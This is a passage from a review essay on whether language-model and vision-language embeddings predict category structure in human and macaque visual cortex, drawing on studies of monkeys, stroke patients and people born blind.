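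This is weak evidence for nesting. Embedding several names together can also reveal the setting, as "fork", "cup" and "dining table" suggest a meal. The improvement in early visual cortex, where animals and objects hardly form groups, also points to something other than a category tree. Lateral cortex may show no improvement because the flat list already includes the label "person", which separates photographs with people from the rest.

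Random samples of photographs, like random triplets of objects, provide little information about the lower levels of a category tree. If ten of 100 photographs showed an animal as the main subject, only 45 of the 4,950 pairwise distances would compare two animals.

One study, *Talking to the brain* (Liu, Zhang and Nie, 2025), mapped several levels of WordNet separately, using explicit labels instead of caption embeddings. To get the labels, Liu and colleagues had BLIP, a model trained on images and text, answer yes-or-no questions about whether each photograph contained a particular thing. They then mapped the brain regions whose responses were associated with a "yes" for "animal", "mammal", "human" and "man". Neighbouring levels shared more active regions than distant ones, which they interpret as a hierarchy in the cortex.

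The labels could produce the same pattern. If BLIP answers consistently, every photograph it labels as a man is also labeled as a human, a mammal and an animal. The maps for "human" and "man" then come from many of the same photographs, so they would overlap even if the brain had no category tree. The study also followed only one chain of categories, without sibling branches such as birds, so it could not test whether two mammals are closer to each other than either is to a bird. The superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in social perception, responded more strongly at each step from "animal" to "man", but this may reflect social content rather than the level of the category.

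Liu and colleagues also clustered the cortical maps of all 80 COCO categories. The five clusters were mainly food and tableware, transport, indoor objects, sports, and a mixed remainder. Animals did not form their own cluster. Bananas grouped with cups, and traffic lights with buses, as expected if the maps reflected which objects appear together in photographs. WordNet groups bananas with other fruit and buses with other vehicles. Grouping by co-occurrence is hard to separate from grouping by category in natural scenes, because the response to a photograph of a banana on a table includes the response to the table.

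Captions could provide a better test if researchers varied only how specifically they name the object. Researchers could caption the same photograph "a beagle on the grass", "a dog on the grass" or "an animal on the grass", and compare how well each version predicts the responses. Testing separately on photographs of animals with similar backgrounds would show whether more specific names improve the predictions beyond distinguishing animals from other things.

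## The same test in monkeys, which have no language

Caption embeddings predict activity in human visual cortex, but the people in those experiments had been naming objects since childhood and may have silently described the photographs to themselves. Either could make visual cortex resemble a language model. Macaques can do neither, so if a text-only model also predicts their IT responses, the match doesn't require language in the brain. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Monkey See, Model Knew* and found that text-only models do predict macaque IT responses.

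### The photographs, the recordings and the models

Conwell and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The human data came from four people who had seen each photograph three times. The researchers also implanted electrodes in six macaques. Of the recording sites, 394 were in the IT of five animals, and 34 were in the V1 of the sixth. Each site recorded the combined spikes of nearby neurons. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a central point while each photograph appeared for 150 milliseconds.

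Thirteen vision models had learned from images alone, without even category labels, so no words had shaped them. Ten vision-language models, such as CLIP, had also learned from text. The researchers gave these 23 models the photographs, and gave 16 language models the captions that people had written for them. They then fitted an encoding model to every voxel and recording site, using 500 photographs, and predicted the responses to the other 500. The scores are average correlations between predicted and measured responses:

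| Region | Vision models | Vision-language models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human OTC | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted high-level visual cortex well in both species. They predicted early visual areas poorly, which is a useful control because an encoding model that could fit any data would have predicted those areas equally well.

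Language models that predicted human OTC better also tended to predict macaque IT better, with a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for vision models. This agreement between species may depend on which models are tested. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared versions of an image network with different learning rules, and their ranking in higher visual areas differed between human fMRI and macaque recordings.

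### What the two species share

Similar scores could still hide a part of human visual cortex that only language explains. To look for it, Conwell and colleagues predicted human OTC from three sources: the monkeys' IT responses (*M*), the best vision model (*V*) and the best language model (*L*). In terms of explained variance, *R*², the part unique to the language model is

*R*²(*M*, *V*, *L*) − *R*²(*M*, *V*).

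Similar subtractions give the other parts. The researchers also ran the analysis in reverse, predicting macaque IT from human OTC and the same two models. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so they are shares of what the three predictors explain together:

| Variance explained by | In human OTC | In macaque IT |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model only | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Language model only | 14.6% | About 0 |
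| Other species only | About 0 | About 0 |
| Other species and vision model | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Other species and language model | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| Both models, but not the other species | About 0 | 13.1% |
| All three | 46.6% | 38.2% |

In human OTC, the monkeys' responses and at least one model shared 67% of this variance. Conwell and colleagues reason that if language made human visual cortex different, the language model should explain more of the remaining third than the vision model. But the language model explained slightly less. They conclude that language models predict visual cortex because text reflects the structure of the visible world.

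The monkey result removes one argument that language affects vision, but it isn't evidence against such an effect. The language model alone explained 14.6% of the variance in people and almost none in monkeys, a difference that language might produce. The vision model's 18.4% doesn't rule out that explanation.

The difference could also come from the recordings. A few hundred sites sample only part of monkey IT, which leaves more of the human data for the models to explain. In an earlier version of the study, *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024), the monkeys' IT responses predicted human OTC with a correlation of 0.25, lower than the captions did. When the researchers used models to predict the part of the human responses that the monkey data had not, vision models scored 0.187 and language models 0.095.

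The reverse analysis also fits poorly with the main scores, where vision models were clearly better on average. The rows that involve the language model add up to about 77% of the variance in macaque IT, and those that involve the vision model add up to about 75%. The mismatch may arise because the analysis used only the one model of each kind that best predicted human OTC.

### Reasons for caution

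The main scores are correlations that weren't corrected for noise, so the similar scores for language models in the two species (0.332 and 0.338) don't show that the models match both species' brain data equally well. Comparing language models with vision models within each species is safer. If we use squared scores as a rough measure of explained variance, language models explained about 83% as much variance as vision models in human OTC but only 59% as much in macaque IT.

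This larger gap in monkeys could mean that language matters in people, or it could come from a general difference between the experiments. The second explanation is possible because the gap was also larger in early visual areas, where language models explained about 28% as much as vision models in people and 10% as much in the one monkey. Bao, Li and colleagues have since recorded from V1, V2 and V4 in two macaques (*An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*), which should allow a better test of the early areas.

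People in the fMRI experiment saw each photograph for three seconds and had to remember it, while the monkeys saw it for less than a sixth of a second and had no task. The fMRI signal also combines early and late activity, including feedback from other regions, whereas the main monkey analysis used only the first 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, which covers only the start of the IT response.

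Conwell and colleagues followed the responses of two monkeys for 500 milliseconds to check whether captions predict later activity better. The scores of vision and language models rose and fell together, and the gap between them stayed stable from 100 to 350 milliseconds. In the human EEG study by Rong and colleagues, however, the language model's best predictions came about a quarter of a second after the image network's. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because EEG picks up signals from far beyond visual cortex, and the monkey analysis averaged over 150 milliseconds at a time, which would hide a short delay.

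As in the human studies, people wrote the captions after looking at the photographs. The language model's success in monkeys therefore shows that what people mention about a scene is related to how monkey IT responds. Conwell and colleagues didn't test whether a plain list of the objects would do as well.

The study also provides little evidence about nested categories, because an encoding score doesn't measure the distances between a model's own vectors. Comparing the distances between photographs, or trees built from those distances, would be more informative. *Triple-N Dataset* provides suitable recordings of more than 30,000 responsive units in five macaques that viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Bao (2026) reports that the distances in these recordings partly agree with those in human fMRI, but this comparison doesn't include a language model.

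### Whether images and text lead to one representation

Conwell and colleagues connect their result with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways because the data reflect the same world. Monkey IT would then be a third system that arrives at much the same arrangement.

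Vision and language models may also agree simply because, as Conwell and colleagues point out, both learn from the internet, where the same subjects appear in images and in text. This explanation doesn't apply to monkeys. But laboratory monkeys have seen few varied natural scenes, so they are unlikely to have learned the structure of the visual world from photographs like those in the experiment. Evolution may have supplied part of it, or the match may depend on fairly simple shapes and textures that go with the objects people mention.

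*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tested how well verbal descriptions capture such features, using 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, the researchers used a computer model of its responses to find the images that should excite it most and least, and had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro describe what these images had in common. They then generated new images from the descriptions. In the computer model, these images drove more than 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 10% for randomly chosen photographs.

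The descriptions ranged from edges in V1 to combinations of form, colour and texture in V4. Words can therefore describe what a monkey's neurons respond to at stages before object categories form groups. The researchers also found partly similar arrangements of items in neural responses, a vision model and a small language model. However, the descriptions came from Gemini, which processes images, and not from the knowledge of a text-only model.

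The hypothesis requires much more than agreement between a text-only model and IT on the broadest division or on a few visible features. If both systems represented the world in the same way, their representations would also match on which animals are most alike and on whether an animal's face is grouped with its body. None of these monkey experiments compares a language model with IT at that level of detail.

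### The case that language changes human visual cortex

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, argue that language does affect human visual cortex. They compared three image networks with the same architecture but different training. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet from images with category labels, and CLIP from images with captions. They used RSA to test whether CLIP's distances matched those in ventral visual cortex, controlling for the other two networks.

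CLIP made a contribution of its own in all four data sets. In two of these, people named pictures of 95 objects. Hearing people spoke and people deaf from early childhood signed, with similar results. In a third, people judged whether fruits and vegetables were typically red. Together, these three data sets showed a stronger effect in the left hemisphere, where most language processing takes place.

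The fourth data set, from three people who viewed the THINGS objects, showed no such bias to the left. These people only had to watch for artificial images, a task that needs no words or knowledge about objects. Chen and colleagues suggest that three people may be too few to reveal the bias. Another explanation may be that naming and colour judgments bring language into visual cortex during the task.

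CLIP was also trained on more images than the other networks. When the researchers compared a version of CLIP with an image-only network, both trained on the same smaller collection, CLIP's advantage disappeared in both naming data sets, and so did the consistent bias to the left. But training on the smaller collection made CLIP much worse, so this control may underestimate the effect of captions.

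Chen and colleagues accept that captions might help a network learn relations that don't depend on language, which could explain results like those from the monkeys. A hammer and a hand, for example, go together in action as well as in text. They therefore studied 33 people whose strokes had spared ventral visual cortex but damaged its connections with language regions to different degrees. If CLIP fits visual cortex because of language, damage to these connections should weaken the fit.

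The more intact a patient's connection to the left angular gyrus, a region involved in language, the better CLIP's own contribution matched the patient's visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.41. For MoCo the correlation was −0.51, so visual cortex looked more like a purely visual network when the connection was more damaged. The corresponding connection to the right hemisphere showed neither effect. In the comparison with matched training images, the correlation for CLIP was still 0.34.

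This is more direct evidence than a comparison between models, but it is limited. The researchers tested connections to six language regions, and only this one gave a significant result (*p* = 0.02), which a simple correction for the number of tests would raise to 0.12. The patients saw only 14 fruits and vegetables, so the experiment can't show whether language affects the division between animals and objects.

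In *When Vision Learns to Speak*, a conference abstract from an overlapping group, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed the same images to people and macaques. CLIP predicted human responses better, while macaque responses were closer to MoCo. CLIP's advantage in people was smaller for animate things and absent in face-selective cortex. If this holds up, language has least influence on animate things, the part of the category tree that people and monkeys share most clearly, and more on inanimate things, which hardly form groups in monkey IT. Conwell's results fit this less well, because the language model's human-specific contribution was relatively strong in an area that responds to bodies.

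Artificial networks can show how language might affect category selectivity. In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025), a network trained only on images already had units selective for faces, bodies and places. A network that had also learned from language had more of these units, but they were less specific. Language therefore wasn't necessary for the selectivity, but it changed how the network distributed category information over its units.

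### Categories that monkeys can learn

Monkeys can also learn to sort pictures by rules that people express in words. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three macaques drag each picture on a touchscreen to one of two boxes and rewarded correct choices with juice. The animals learned to separate animate from inanimate things within about six days, getting roughly 90% correct. They also learned to separate mammals from reptiles and amphibians, monkeys from other mammals, and tools from electronics.

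The monkeys applied the rules to kinds of objects they had not seen in training, so they had not just memorised pictures. They could also tell animate from inanimate objects when shown silhouettes, which have no visible eyes or mouth, and close-ups of animals whose legs were out of view, so no single feature such as eyes, a mouth or legs explains their choices.

Some rules were too hard for the monkeys. They scored between 46% and 64% when sorting things related to fire from things related to water, and performed at chance when sorting objects from Western culture from those from Eastern culture. People did both almost perfectly. Image networks trained without language also did poorly on these two rules, while CLIP performed above chance. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of errors was closest to that of networks trained without language, and the human pattern was closest to that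 of networks trained with it.

Monkeys can therefore learn every level from "animate" to "monkey" from appearance, without names. Because the researchers rewarded each rule separately, the experiment doesn't show that the monkeys connected the levels, for example by treating all mammals as animals. It also tests which categories monkeys can learn to tell apart. They can learn to tell tools from electronics, even though tools had no matching node in Kiani's tree.

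### Animals among objects in people born blind

People blind from birth provide the opposite test to monkeys, because they have language but not sight. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, played 24 sounds to 16 people who had lost their sight at birth or before the age of four. The sounds came from eight categories: human voices, other human sounds, birds, mammals, tools, other objects that fit in the hand, large machines, and environmental scenes. Seventeen sighted people heard the same sounds, and another 16 saw pictures from the same categories.

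The researchers trained a classifier to tell each pair of categories apart from fMRI responses in ventral visual cortex, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then clustered the eight categories into two, three and four groups:

| | Sighted, pictures | Blind, sounds | Sighted, sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | 71% | 57% | 54% |
| Two groups | Living and non-living | Humans and everything else | No clear living–non-living division |
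| Three groups | Humans, animals, non-living | Human voices, other human sounds, everything else | No clear division of humans and animals |

In blind people, birds and mammals were grouped with tools, machines and scenes, but much of the structure was still present. The distances in blind listeners correlated at 0.34 with those in sighted viewers, compared with 0.10 for sighted listeners. They followed the participants' judgments of similarity, not the pitch of the sounds. Location in the cortex was most similar across the groups for large objects and places, and least similar for animals.

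This seems to contradict the finding, reviewed by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, that blindness leaves the animate–inanimate gradient unaltered. The kind of stimulus may explain the difference. Mattioni and colleagues chose sounds because words can call up existing knowledge. A blind person who hears the word "horse" may remember that a horse is alive, but may hear the sound of a horse as just part of the surroundings. The blind participants also rated animal sounds as close to environmental sounds. The researchers suggest that sighted people mostly learn that animals are animate by watching them, while blind people often know an animal's shape only from a small model.

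The blind participants could talk about animals as well as anyone, but their visual cortex didn't group animals with people when they heard the sounds. Monkeys have this grouping without any language. These results suggest that the widest division in the IT tree depends more on sight than on words, while a separation of humans from everything else can develop without sight.

This conclusion is less certain because the sighted listeners' responses to the sounds didn't show the living–non-living division either, even though they had seen animals all their lives. Sound may therefore be a poor way to evoke the division in anyone. Classification accuracy was also low for both groups, and each category's position in the tree, including that of "mammals", depends on only three recordings. The experiment couldn't test the division between faces and bodies, which have no obvious equivalents in sound.

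The study also could not test whether the blind participants' visual cortex follows the statistics of text. Mattioni and colleagues considered adding an RDM based on how words occur in language, but for their stimuli it was too similar to the category-based RDM. Separating the two would require items from different categories whose names appear in similar texts, such as a cow and a tractor.
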